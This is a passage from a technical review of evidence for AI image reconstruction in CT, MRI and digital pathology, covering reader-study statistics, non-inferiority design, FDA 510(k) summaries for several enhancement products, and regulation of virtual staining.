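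The study may exaggerate the effect of dose, because the radiologist who established the true lesions relied partly on the standard-dose scans, and the team took the low-dose scans slightly later, when the contrast in the liver had faded a little. Neither problem affects the comparison between methods at the same dose. The lower dose therefore probably caused most of the loss in the 2022 study, and the network probably did not make up for it, although Njølstad and colleagues used a different comparator and tested only one manufacturer's network.

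The starting dose also matters, because a percentage reduction on a label means little without it. Jensen and colleagues cut the scanner output by 65%, from 34.9 to 12.2 mGy, which was below the standard dose at Njølstad's hospital.

Some studies of liver CT are more favourable. According to Njølstad and colleagues, readers in *Low-dose liver CT* found 32 of 33 lesions of 5 mm or less on images reconstructed by a network and 26 with iterative reconstruction. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more lesions on a network's images. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT* reports a prospective study in which readers detected liver metastases about equally well with 45% less radiation, but the researchers changed the type of scan as well as the dose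 and the reconstruction. A network may well help readers at a given dose, but the evidence that it allows a large dose cut without losing small lesions is much weaker.

### Several readers and several cases

A reader who marks everything as suspicious will miss no lesions, so counting the lesions found is not enough to measure accuracy. Researchers therefore often ask readers to score their suspicion for each patient, for example from 0 to 100, and calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

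Radiologists differ in skill and patients differ in difficulty, so a multi-reader, multi-case analysis has to allow for both. In a simplified form, the variance of the measured difference between two methods is

V(readers) ÷ R + V(cases) ÷ N + V(both) ÷ (R × N)

where R is the number of readers, N is the number of cases, and each V measures how much the difference varies from one reader or case to the next. Adding cases does nothing to shrink the first term. A study with two readers and a thousand patients may still say little about other radiologists.

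*Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent studies of accelerated MRI, had eight experienced radiologists read scans from 120 men, 25 of whom had significant cancer. The team discarded part of the stored data to simulate scans three and six times as fast, and a network reconstructed the images. Each radiologist read 40 cases in each of three sessions, four weeks apart.

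| Measure | Full scan | Three times as fast | Six times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| AUC, T2-weighted images alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with unaccelerated diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The quality scores held up while the AUC fell. The p-value for the fall on T2-weighted images was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that sixfold acceleration caused no statistically significant reduction in detection. They also describe a downward trend and ask for prospective studies. The reference standard favored the full scan, since 71 of the 95 men counted as free of significant cancer were classified that way because radiologists saw nothing suspicious on the original MRI. The fast scans were also simulated, so they could not show the main benefit of speed, which is that patients move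 less.

The confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of patients but not from the choice of the eight readers. Agreement between readers fell on the fastest T2-weighted images, sharply in one of the three groups, so performance might drop more for other radiologists than it did for these eight.

### Non-inferiority and the size of a trial

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two methods perform equally well, because a small study may have too few patients to detect a real loss in performance. *How to demonstrate similarity by using noninferiority and equivalence statistical testing* explains that an ordinary test of difference cannot establish whether the methods perform equally well, whatever its result.

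Before a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose a margin M, the largest loss in performance they would accept from the new method. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the loss, and they may call the new method non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below M. *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* adapts multi-reader analysis to this kind of test.

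In the prostate study, van Lohuizen and colleagues estimated that AUC fell by 0.04 with T2-weighted images acquired six times faster, with an interval from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. The averages in the table differ by 0.06. The faster images would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of either 0.05 or 0.10.

No formula sets the margin, so researchers have to judge how much accuracy patients would reasonably give up for a lower dose or a shorter scan. Njølstad and colleagues planned their study around a margin of 5 percentage points and an expected detection rate of 95%. A fall from 95% to 90% would double the number of missed lesions. That loss might be reasonable for harmless cysts but unacceptable for metastases that would change a patient's operation.

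In a non-inferiority study, the choice of outcome matters as much as the margin. In *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography*, Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026) claim non-inferior image quality for scans of the lung arteries, which is different from claiming that readers find blood clots as often.

The margin also determines how many lesions a trial needs. A standard formula is

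n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ M²

where p is the expected detection rate, 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly accepting an inferior method to 5%, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the methods are equally good. With p at 0.95 and M at 0.05, n is 235, the number Njølstad and colleagues planned for. Halving the margin raises it to about 940. Their readers in fact found only 83% of lesions at the standard dose, and at that rate the formula gives about 700, twice as many as the study had. The formula treats the two sets of images as separate groups, so a study that shows the same lesions both ways may need fewer. Njølstad and colleagues in the end reported tests of difference, not a verdict on non-inferiority.

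Lesions in one patient are not independent, which further increases the number a study needs. The 348 lesions in the Norwegian study came from 44 people, an average of 7.9 each. If m is the number of lesions per patient and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is the number of lesions divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 348 lesions would provide about as much information as 206 independent ones.

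Ordinary recruitment is impractical for rare findings. If one scan in 200 shows a particular lesion, a trial that needs 235 scans with that lesion has to collect about 47,000. Researchers usually recruit people already known to have the disease instead. This makes the trial feasible, but readers who expect disease look harder, and patients with a confirmed cancer often have more obvious lesions. The prostate review identified seven studies that were less representative because of how they selected participants, including some that enrolled only men who had had a biopsy or surgery.

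### Interchangeability

Two methods can have the same average accuracy and still miss different patients. An interchangeability study asks whether swapping one for the other would change the answer for an individual. It compares the disagreement that the new method causes with the disagreement that already exists between radiologists. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, which tests a simplified scan of the spine, defines the result as

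individual equivalence index = agreement when both readers use the old method − agreement when one reader uses the old method and the other the new

If two radiologists agree on 85% of patients when both read conventional images, and on 83% when one of them reads the new images, the index is the difference, 2 points. The researchers resample the patients many times to get a confidence interval for the index, then check whether the interval falls within a margin.

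Interchangeability testing requires no biopsy or other proof of the diagnosis, so it suits torn cartilage and back pain, where surgeons operate on few patients. But agreement between two methods is not enough to show that one can replace the other. In *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014), a semi-automated measurement of the aortic valve agreed with the manual one 87.6% of the time, yet replacing the manual measurement would have increased disagreements by between 1.7% and 12.2%.

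The design produced some of the best evidence for accelerated MRI. In *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), Johnson, Lin and colleagues trained a network on 298 knee examinations and then scanned 170 patients with both a conventional protocol and one that took nearly half the time. Unlike the prostate team, they scanned the patients faster. Six specialists scored the likelihood of torn ligaments and menisci and of damaged bone marrow and cartilage. The two protocols were diagnostically equivalent, and the readers preferred the images from the faster one. The result agrees with an earlier comparison in 108 patients that NYU Langone describes. *Deep Learning Reconstruction for Accelerated Spine MRI* (2023) applies the same design to the spine.

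Like PSNR, the index can miss the loss of rare findings. Suppose a certain tumour appears in 2% of patients and the network erases it every time. Agreement would fall by at most about 2 percentage points, so the network would pass a study with a 5-point margin, even if it erased the tumour in about three of 170 patients. An interchangeability study therefore supports claims only about findings common enough to affect overall agreement, such as a torn meniscus in a knee clinic.

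*Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* also reports favourable accuracy. Four radiologists read scans of 88 consecutive patients. Sensitivity for rotator cuff tears was 98–100% with twofold acceleration and 95–98% with fourfold, and specificity was at least 99% for both. The small drop in sensitivity at the higher acceleration resembles the pattern in the prostate.

Manufacturers' employees often take part in such studies. Authors from Siemens and Subtle Medical helped write Tang, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Deep learning reconstruction for lumbar spine MRI acceleration*, which had 31 patients and two readers. United Imaging staff contributed to Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Clinical feasibility test of 60 kVp double-low-dose coronary CT angiography*, which had 89 patients. Engineers who know the product can improve a study, but their employers have an interest in the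 result, so setting and publishing a margin in advance is especially valuable.

### Less contrast and less tracer

Studies that reduce the injected dose of a drug or tracer have to count false lesions as well as missed ones, because the software supplies brightness that the injection would have produced. The breast MRI experiment by Heidarikahkesh and colleagues shows how uncertain a small comparison can be. The detection program found 63 of the 69 cancers on images with real contrast and 58 on images with computed contrast. It found two only on the computed images, so it missed seven there that it had found on the real ones.

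McNemar's test, the usual method for such paired results, uses only the nine cancers on which the two images disagreed. If the images were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the true loss could be as large as about 14 percentage points (the one-sided 95% bound), so the computed images would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 or even 10 points. A trial with human readers should include enough women without cancer to count false bright spots, each of which could lead to a biopsy.

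The time between scans can confound comparisons of low-iodine and standard CT. *Image Quality and Lesion Detectability of Low-Concentration Iodine Contrast* shows a 4 mm liver lesion that two reviewers saw much better on a low-iodine scan processed by a contrast-boosting network than on a standard scan. The two scans were 11 months apart, so the lesion may have changed.

The false liver spots that Akita and colleagues counted are a strong warning about low-dose PET, despite the small groups. At the lowest dose, 16 of 30 patients had at least two false spots, which is consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 72%. None of the 30 patients at the standard dose had that many, but the true rate there could still be nearly 10%. Small studies are much better at exposing common failures than at ruling out uncommon ones. Researchers could also avoid comparing different groups of patients.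 A PET scanner can store each decay it records, so a computer can discard most of the decays from a full scan and reconstruct an image from the rest, which readers can compare with the full-data image from the same person.

### Can readers be blinded?

Readers may recognise how an image was reconstructed even when researchers remove its label. Radiologists have called iterative CT images "blotchy" or "plastic", and a network that removes 40% of the noise also visibly changes the image. A reader who recognises the network's images may favour them because they look modern, or search them more carefully out of distrust.

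Opinion scores are the most vulnerable to reader bias, since a preference changes the score itself. The prostate review singles out one study in which readers saw the two kinds of image side by side without blinding. They could favour the method they expected to be better, and their first rating could influence the next. Detection studies with an independent reference standard are less vulnerable, because recognising a network's style does not tell a reader where a metastasis is. Recognising the style can still affect how readily the reader calls a faint spot a lesion, so researchers should report false alarms along with lesions found.

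Showing images in random order, with several weeks between sessions, reduces the influence of memory. Researchers can also ask readers to guess which method produced each image and publish how often the guesses were right. They can also include standard-dose images reconstructed by the network, as Njølstad and colleagues did, so that readers cannot safely infer a low dose from a smooth texture.

Blinding makes the comparison fairer but less like hospital work. Radiologists normally have earlier scans and the patient's history, and Njølstad's readers had neither. Earlier scans could help a radiologist notice that a known lesion has disappeared, but they help less with spotting a new one.

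### From one task to another

Good results on one task apply to another only if the second task requires no additional information from the scan. Even within one organ, the network in the Norwegian study worked at lower doses for most lesions larger than 10 mm but not for smaller ones. A hospital could reasonably use these results to justify a lower-dose scan for following a large, stable tumour, but not for a patient whose surgeon needs to know about every 5 mm metastasis.

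The knee trial is even less relevant to the liver. A torn ligament is usually large and distinct, while a small metastasis differs only slightly from healthy liver. Good results in knees show that a particular network, scanner and speed preserve the structures that orthopaedic surgeons ask about. They are weak evidence about faint lesions, or about another manufacturer's network on the same knees. Results for the prostate are also mixed. According to the review, readers in one study were as accurate as before at judging whether cancer had spread beyond the gland, and readers in another were less accurate.

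Learned reconstruction can reduce the performance of image-reading software without affecting human readers. In two of the prostate studies, detection algorithms trained on conventional images performed worse on images that a network had reconstructed. A hospital that installs a new reconstruction method may therefore need to test its detection software again.

Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the benefits of learned reconstruction vary with the algorithm, its strength setting, the dose, the scanner and the task. Qurashi also finds that evidence on diagnostic accuracy and patient outcomes is limited and often comes from one centre or one manufacturer. A manufacturer with a limited budget should therefore start by testing the hardest task it expects the images to be used for, at the lowest dose or fastest setting on the label. For abdominal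 CT, that task would be finding liver metastases of 5 mm or less.

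## What the public clearance files contain

The 510(k) summary, which the manufacturer writes and the FDA publishes with its clearance letter, is the main public record of the evidence behind a 510(k) clearance. Delfino and colleagues note that most of the many AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology. A handful of summaries shows what kinds of evidence the FDA has accepted for image software, but cannot represent all of these devices.

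### GE's network and its later versions

The FDA cleared GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction, sold as TrueFidelity, in April 2019. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, it was the first CT reconstruction with a deep neural network to win FDA clearance. Canon's AiCE for CT followed two months later. Innolitics reproduces the summary of GE's clearance. GE's trained network was compared with a single predicate, ASiR-V, the company's own iterative method from 2014, which uses a hand-designed statistical model.

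GE took the raw data from 60 past cases and reconstructed each one with both methods. It divided nine radiologists by specialty (body and limbs, head and neck, and heart and blood vessels), so three read each case. They saw the two images side by side, rated them on a five-point scale for diagnostic quality, and gave their preferences on sharpness and noise texture. One radiologist then checked faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and confirmed that the images were of diagnostic quality. GE did not publish the readers' ratings or the number of lesions in the final check.

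In the laboratory, GE's engineers also reconstructed the same raw data with both the network and ASiR-V, so the dose was identical. Their tests included the low-contrast phantoms with a model observer, a thin tungsten wire for sharpness, and metal objects for streaks. This design supports the claim that the network is no worse than ASiR-V at a given dose. The findings of the liver study by Njølstad and colleagues, which also tested TrueFidelity, are consistent with that claim. The design cannot justify a dose lower than the one a hospital already uses with ASiR-V.

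In July 2022 the FDA cleared the network for an older family of scanners, the Discovery CT750 HD. FDA records list this as a special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device, with the 2019 network as the predicate. In the summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, GE states that the software met all its design requirements and performance criteria and that engineers repeated "the same set of tests" as before, but gives no results. GE lists only engineering tests, so the radiologists probably did not repeat the reader study, although the quoted phrase would literally include it.

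GE trained the 2019 network specifically on its Revolution CT scanners. The 2022 summary describes the algorithm as unchanged, but GE does not state whether it retrained the network on data from the older scanners, which have different detectors and noise. By April 2023 GE had at least six clearances for products with this name.

### Five summaries compared

| Product | Indication | Predicate | Test data | Readers | Evidence on lesions | Change control plan |
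|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE network, 2019 | CT of the head, whole body, heart and vessels | ASiR-V, not AI | Phantoms; 60 cases | Nine, three per case | One radiologist's check, no counts | None |
| GE network, 2022 | Same | GE's 2019 network | Bench tests on older scanners | None reported | No results published | None |
| ClariCT.AI, 2019 | Enhancing CT images from any scanner | Zia, not AI | Phantom; processed clinical images | None reported | No results published | None |
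| AiMIFY, 2024 | Strengthening contrast in brain MRI | SubtleMR, a denoiser | 95 brain scans, 57 with lesions | Three | Visibility scores, sizes, false lesions | Yes |
| SubtleHD-CT, 2026 | Enhancing CT images from any scanner | ClariCT.AI | Three phantoms; 270 cases | Number not given | Simulated disks in phantoms | None |

None of the indications names a disease, and none of the manufacturers reports how many real lesions readers found and missed with and without the software.

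Two MRI products fit the same pattern. The FDA cleared SubtleHD for all body parts in February 2025. According to Innolitics, its testing included measurements from 17 body regions and a reader study of 205 image pairs. Innolitics' *SubtleHD (1.x)* also lists a change control plan. The second product, a reconstruction method, uses a network to correct phase errors, which are errors in the timing of the MRI signal. A US radiologist judged the quality of its images from 34 past datasets. These included prostate and liver cancers, Innolitics reports, and the manufacturer added published studies as further evidence.

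### Pass marks for SubtleHD-CT

Subtle Medical, a California company, also sells SubtlePET, which enhances images from PET scans done up to four times faster, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. The FDA cleared the company's first CT product, SubtleHD-CT (K254120), on 15 May 2026, according to Innolitics, and the company announced the clearance in June. The FDA (2026) file gives more detail than GE's, including the pass marks, some of which are very lenient.

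To pass the artifact test, the software had to introduce no artifacts that could affect diagnosis "in any image". Radiologists scored the images on a three-point scale, and Subtle Medical reports that the software passed because the average was 2 or better. An average cannot show that no image had such an artifact. Suppose that 1 means an artifact that could affect diagnosis, 2 means a harmless one and 3 means none. If 100 of the 270 cases scored 1 and the other 170 scored 3, the average would be 2.26, a pass. Nothing suggests that the real scores looked like this, but the company could have shown whether any image failed by publishing the number of cases with the worst score.

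The pass mark for noise texture was that the noise's average and peak frequencies should stay within 0.5 cycles per millimetre of the original image's. Some of the phantom images had pixels 0.977 mm wide. The finest stripes that such an image can hold along a row have a frequency of

1 ÷ (2 × 0.977) = 0.51 cycles per millimetre

so the permitted change covers almost the whole range. A network could turn fine grain into coarse blotches and still pass.

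The evidence on faint objects comes from simulated lesions. Those in the FDA-supplied digital phantom have the same sizes and contrasts as the disks in the disputed LCD-CT tool. Subtle Medical reports, without giving figures, that its software raised the detectability index in every test. These tests used only images from filtered back projection, and the company warns that use with iterative or learned reconstruction "may result in unknown performance". The 270 cases shown to readers did include images from iterative or learned reconstruction. The indication covers CT images from any scanner, and the announcement, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), promises better detection of faint objects "across CT imaging".

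The 270 cases covered 12 body regions, an average of about 22 each. The musculoskeletal group's lowest, average and highest doses are all 15.50 mGy, which suggests that it contained a single case. The patients' conditions included stroke, fractures and tumours. Subtle Medical asked readers whether the enhanced image was at least as useful as the original beside it, but did not ask them to find these conditions.

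A more substantial safeguard is Subtle Medical's statement that radiologists should use the enhanced image alongside the original. The one-sentence indication omits this instruction. The instruction also protects patients less if a hospital lowers the dose because it has the software, since the original image is then noisier.

### AiMIFY's false lesions

AiMIFY, another Subtle Medical product, strengthens the brightening that gadolinium produces in brain MRI. Unlike the breast software that Heidarikahkesh and colleagues tested, AiMIFY needs images from a normal injection. Its summary, in Innolitics' *AiMIFY (1.x)*, is the only one of the five that includes a false-lesion rate.

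Three neuroradiologists examined 95 scans with and without the software. They found no false lesions in 73% of cases. In 14%, false lesions had a major impact on diagnosis. Subtle Medical attributes 4 of those 14 percentage points to the software, 2 to poor input images and 8 to both, so the software contributed to major errors in 12% of cases. The percentages probably refer to the 285 readings (three per scan) rather than to patients. In the same study, blood vessels on the standard images were likely to affect diagnosis in 3.51% of "cases", which matches 10 of 285 readings but no whole number of the 95 scans. On that basis, the software contributed to major errors in about 34 readings.

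All the readers judged the standard image sufficient to identify the false lesions. This is a reasonable argument for clearance, because the indication requires the normal dose of gadolinium, so the standard image always exists. But the readers had both images in front of them and had been asked about false lesions. A radiologist with a long list of scans may not check each bright spot as carefully.

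Subtle Medical wrote a caution for users based on the result. AiMIFY may look like the most dangerous product in a comparison of the five summaries only because the company counted something that the others did not.

The company describes AiMIFY as validated for lesions of 1.23 to 7.08 cubic centimetres "with 95% CI", although it tested lesions from 0.02 to 59.83 cubic centimetres. The narrower range looks like a confidence interval for the average lesion volume, not the range of sizes over which the software works. Many brain metastases are smaller than 1.23 cubic centimetres, the volume of a ball about 13 mm across. Lesions under one cubic centimetre did receive higher visibility scores with the software (3.57 against 2.71 out of 4).

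The FDA also authorised a change control plan, and under the clearance letter Subtle Medical needs no new 510(k) for changes that follow the plan. The company plans to retrain the network for more contrast agents, scanner models and medical conditions, and for infants and children. It may also add a feature that dims blood vessels, which it must test on lesions that look like vessels. New versions must meet the original pass marks, but false lesions were an exploratory measure with no pass mark. Unless the unpublished plan sets a limit, a retrained version could produce more false lesions and still qualify under the plan.

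### A chain of predicates from 1992 to 2026

SubtleHD-CT's predicate was ClariCT.AI, made by the Korean company ClariPi. The chain of predicates leads back to a program for MRI scanners that the FDA cleared in December 1992.

| Cleared | Product | Main change from its predicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | IES Image Enhancement System | Start of this chain; enhances MRI |
| 2000 | SharpView | Runs on a PC instead of the scanner's computer |
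| 2003 | SharpView, modified | Accepts several kinds of scan, not only MRI |
| 2016 | Zia | Reduces noise in CT only, with a different method |
| 2019 | ClariCT.AI | Uses deep learning |
| 2021 | ClariCT.AI, modified | Can run through online AI marketplaces |
| 2026 | SubtleHD-CT | Uses another company's network, for more body regions |

The first product cleaned up grainy images from weak MRI magnets, using algorithms that the Swedish company ContextVision had written to analyse satellite data. Diagnostic Imaging's *MRI image processing buffs low-field's image* (1993) reported a price of $99,000 and described the results as "prettier, although not necessarily more diagnostic". The product was meant to help imaging centres with old scanners win referrals. Innolitics' *SHARPVIEW IMAGE ENHANCEMENT SYSTEM* records that SharpView used the same core software.

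According to Innolitics, ContextVision used laboratory and user tests to support the 2003 change, which widened the indication from MRI images to "multi-modality images" and made the later steps possible. AuntMinnie's *ContextVision gets FDA OK for image enhancement system* (2003) mentions MRI, ultrasound and general X-ray as uses, but not CT. An ultrasound enhancer from 2014 cites the 2003 clearance, according to Innolitics, and a CT denoiser used it as a predicate in 2016.

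The indication for that CT denoiser, Zia, in the FDA file includes a useful warning that the processing is "not effective" for lesions smaller than 2 mm. According to Innolitics, the CT program PixelShine had a similar limit of 3 mm, and the MRI program iQMR had one of 1.5 mm. ClariCT.AI's indication has no such limit. In the FDA (2019) file, ClariPi includes Zia's warning in its comparison table, attributes the difference between the products to the noise-reduction method, and asserts that this has no effect on safety. Its summary contains no result for lesions under 2 mm. ClariPi may have had good evidence that its network preserves these lesions, but a hospital cannot learn that from the public file.

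A long chain of predicates does not by itself mean a program is unsafe, because the FDA can ask for more evidence than the predicate needed, and the published evidence did grow. Zia's maker tested 81 sets of phantom images and required at least 10% less noise, with CT brightness accurate to within 1 Hounsfield unit. Subtle Medical used three phantoms and a reader study. However, both companies compared their output with unprocessed images, not with their predicate's output. No published result in those files shows whether each program preserves lesions as well as its predicate.

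### Whether the files identify generative networks

None of the five summaries mentions a diffusion model or adversarial training. GE describes a "dedicated Deep Neural Network", while Subtle Medical describes convolutional networks and, for AiMIFY, the U-Net design. This does not rule out generative training, because a developer can train the same U-Net on matched pairs or use it as the generator in a GAN. The clearance language for ClariPulmo, a lung CT program, comes close to describing image synthesis. According to Innolitics, the program uses U-Nets for "image-to-image translation" from sharp to smooth images and from noisy to cleaner ones, to improve lung measurements. A public register of generative reconstruction products would therefore need training information that these companies did not publish.

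### Missing from the summary or missing from the file

A summary is a small part of an application. In 2024, the FDA released the 510(k) file for an unrelated device under a freedom-of-information request, and the summary is only Section 5 of that file. For ClearRead CT, a lung program, the FDA database lists a releasable version of the 510(k) separately from the summary. If a number is missing from a summary, that is therefore only weak evidence that reviewers never saw it.

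ClariPi states that its CT denoising software "does not require clinical studies" to demonstrate equivalence, and it repeated the statement for the 2021 version, as Innolitics shows. ClariPi processed clinical images in 2019, including low-dose and high-dose scans of the same patients, but it reports no study with readers. The FDA evidently accepted a learned denoiser for CT of the head, chest, heart and abdomen without such a study.

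In other cases the manufacturer ran a test but left the results out of the summary. GE must have had ratings from its nine radiologists and measurements from the older scanners, and Subtle Medical must know how many radiologists read its 270 cases. Publishing these figures would take the companies little effort and would let hospitals judge how large the differences were.

A missing test result is hardest to interpret when the manufacturer never mentions the test. GE, for example, does not report how many metastases its readers missed, and it may never have counted them. A hospital can ask the manufacturer before buying, or request the releasable file from the FDA.

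## Digital pathology and computer-generated stains

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have FDA authorisation to sell a virtual stain or a generative slide enhancer for diagnosis, so pathology has no clearance files like those for CT and MRI enhancers. The FDA has authorised systems that photograph ordinary stained slides and display them on screen. Its requirements for those systems are the best available guide to what it would ask of a virtual stain.

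### From glass slide to screen

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from slices of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A technician fixes the tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, slices it and stains it. The usual stain is haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei bluish purple and the surrounding material pink. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) uses antibodies to show where a particular protein is. For example, the strength of the brown colour in a stain for the protein HER2 helps doctors decide whether a breast cancer patient should receive drugs that target it.

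In whole-slide imaging, a scanner replaces the microscope. According to FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016), a motorised stage moves the slide in steps while a camera photographs one small field at a time, and software stitches the fields into a single image of 1 to 20 gigabytes. The scanner's software also corrects exposure, white balance and colour. The viewing program may let the pathologist sharpen the image or change its colours.

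Learned software can alter the image much more. Colour normalisation makes slides from different laboratories look alike. Many programs start from the amount of light that each pixel absorbs:

−log₁₀(I ÷ I₀) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂

Here I is the light that passes through the tissue, I₀ is the light that passes through clear glass, v₁ and v₂ are the colours of the two dyes, and c₁ and c₂ are their amounts. The program replaces the slide's dye colours with those of a reference slide, and often rescales the amounts so that the darkest staining matches. Rescaling is useful for H&E but risky for HER2. If the reference slide's darkest brown is 1.2 and a patient's is 0.4, the program triples every brown value, so a weakly positive tumour looks strongly positive.

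Deblurring and refocusing correct for the shallow focus of a microscope lens. A typical high-power lens keeps a layer only about 1 micrometre thick in focus, but a tissue section is often 4 micrometres thick. To save time, most scanners measure the focus at a sample of points, so uneven tissue between them can be blurred. A network can compute a sharp version, but if the blur has removed the fine texture of a nucleus, the network can only fill in a typical texture. Pathologists use the texture of the nucleus to tell a dividing cell from a dying one.

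Super-resolution from 0.5 to 0.25 micrometres per pixel quadruples the number of pixels, but the scanner has measured only a quarter of them.

Virtual staining can produce a stained image from an unstained section or convert an H&E image into an IHC one. Its main attraction is that it saves tissue. Each chemical stain uses up a section, and a small biopsy can run out before the laboratory has done the genetic tests (Buntz, 2026, *Pictor Labs launches NVIDIA-powered on-prem AI staining at USCAP 2026*).

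### What the FDA requires of slide-imaging systems

Whole-slide imaging systems are class II devices with special controls, which are extra requirements for one type of device. The regulation, 21 CFR 864.3700, describes them as producing images that "would otherwise be appropriate for manual visualization by conventional light microscopy". A virtual stain made from an unstained section fits this description poorly, because unstained tissue is almost transparent and a pathologist could not read it under the microscope.

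A related regulation, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, covers programs that provide information about the presence, location and characteristics of important areas on a scanned slide. Virtual staining software produces an image instead of this information. The first company to seek authorisation for such software would therefore probably need the De Novo route, unless the FDA considered the product risky enough for class III.

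The special controls include a labelling warning, reproduced in FindLaw's *Whole slide imaging system*, that pathologists should examine the glass slide under a microscope if they doubt that they can interpret the case from the device alone. This is a strong safeguard for an ordinary scan, but for a virtual stain the laboratory would have to stain the tissue first, and it may already have used the tissue for something else.

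#### Technical tests

The FDA's nonbinding 2016 guidance asks manufacturers to describe and test each part of the system, from the lamp to the display, and then to test several parts together. For a system test, the manufacturer measures a test object independently, calculates what a perfect system would show, and reports how the real output differs.

To test colour, the manufacturer scans a slide of coloured patches that ideally absorb light as stained tissue does. It compares the true colours, the colours it intends to display and the colours that appear on the screen, and it should justify any intended difference from the true colours. Colour normalisation deliberately changes colours, so its maker would have to justify it.

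The guidance suits fixed corrections better than learned ones. A network could reproduce every coloured patch accurately and still change the texture of a nucleus, just as a denoiser can pass a water-phantom test and still delete a faint lesion. The focus test is more useful for learned corrections because manufacturers can run it on real slides, with extra cases of uneven tissue. The guidance excludes special stains, fluorescence imaging and studies of diagnosis.

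#### Diagnosis on screen and under the microscope

In April 2017, the FDA authorised Philips's IntelliSite Pathology Solution, the first whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis in the United States. According to Innolitics' *Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution*, the company used past surgical cases to show that the system was non-inferior to the microscope. In the trial, published by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues in 2018, 16 pathologists read 1,992 cases on screen and under the microscope. Their diagnoses differed from the original diagnosis in a clinically important way in 4.9% of on-screen readings and 4.6% of microscope readings. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was about 1 percentage point, below the non-inferiority margin of 4 points.

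Innolitics reports that Philips later tested version 5.1 on 952 cases (1,735 slides) from three sites. The main outcome was again the rate of major disagreement between screen and microscope.

These trials are more demanding than the evidence in the radiology summaries, although the indications are just as general. Philips had to compare diagnoses even though its indication names no disease. A mixed caseload is therefore a practical way to test a general-purpose imaging product, but such a trial, like an interchangeability study, can miss the loss of a rare finding.

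#### Scanner, viewer and display

The FDA first authorised scanner, software and display as one system, and it still ties them together. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for version 5.1 of the Philips system lists three scanner models and the image-management software as parts of one product. According to Innolitics, an earlier version, 2.6.1, needed a new 510(k) for one major change, a different display.

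Companies can now submit the parts of a digital pathology system separately, because the FDA has different product codes for whole systems, displays and viewing software, as Innolitics' *21 CFR 864.3700* shows. A clearance for viewing software still specifies the scanner. Indica Labs' HALO AP Dx is for slides from one Hamamatsu model, Medical Device Network reported. Proscia's Concentriq AP-Dx, cleared in August 2026, works with Leica's Aperio GT 450 DX, according to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026), which also reports that the clearance includes cloud use and a predetermined change control plan.

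A company selling a separate slide enhancer would have to fit it between a named scanner and a named viewer. It could not easily obtain an indication covering images from any scanner, as ClariPi and Subtle Medical have for CT in radiology. The narrower approach is safer for learned software because a network may behave differently on another manufacturer's images.

The FDA's product classification also limits whole-slide systems to formalin-fixed, paraffin-embedded surgical tissue, which excludes frozen sections and loose cells.

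### Evidence that no virtual stain is authorised

By 28 April 2026 the FDA had authorised 51 AI devices in pathology and related fields, but only seven analysed whole-slide images, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). Three are recent prostate cancer tools and four are systems from 2004 to 2009 that score stains. None of the seven generates a new stain.

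Pictor Labs, which grew out of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), sells virtual stains made from unstained tissue and from H&E slides. Its vice-president of product told Buntz in April 2026 that the products were for research use only and the company was still evaluating regulatory routes. MedTech Spectrum's *Pictor Labs advances virtual staining workflows for integrated tissue analysis* also describes them as lacking FDA clearance or approval for diagnosis. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026) reported that the FDA cleared a scanner and AI-assisted quality-control software from Leica in August 2026, but neither is a virtual stain.

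The evidence is weaker for enhancement inside a scanner, because Innolitics identified AI devices from the wording of public records. It would have missed a scanner whose manufacturer used a neural network for focus or colour without mentioning it.

The FDA reviews pathology software as an in vitro diagnostic, a product for testing specimens taken from the body. Innolitics says that FDA reviewers therefore consider the algorithm and also the stains, scanners and laboratory procedures behind the images. A company with a virtual stain should expect to show that the stain works on tissue prepared in several laboratories.

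### Tests developed within one laboratory

A laboratory can also develop a test for use only on its own premises. For decades the FDA claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but seldom used it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for them. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that laboratory testing is a professional service, not a device. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

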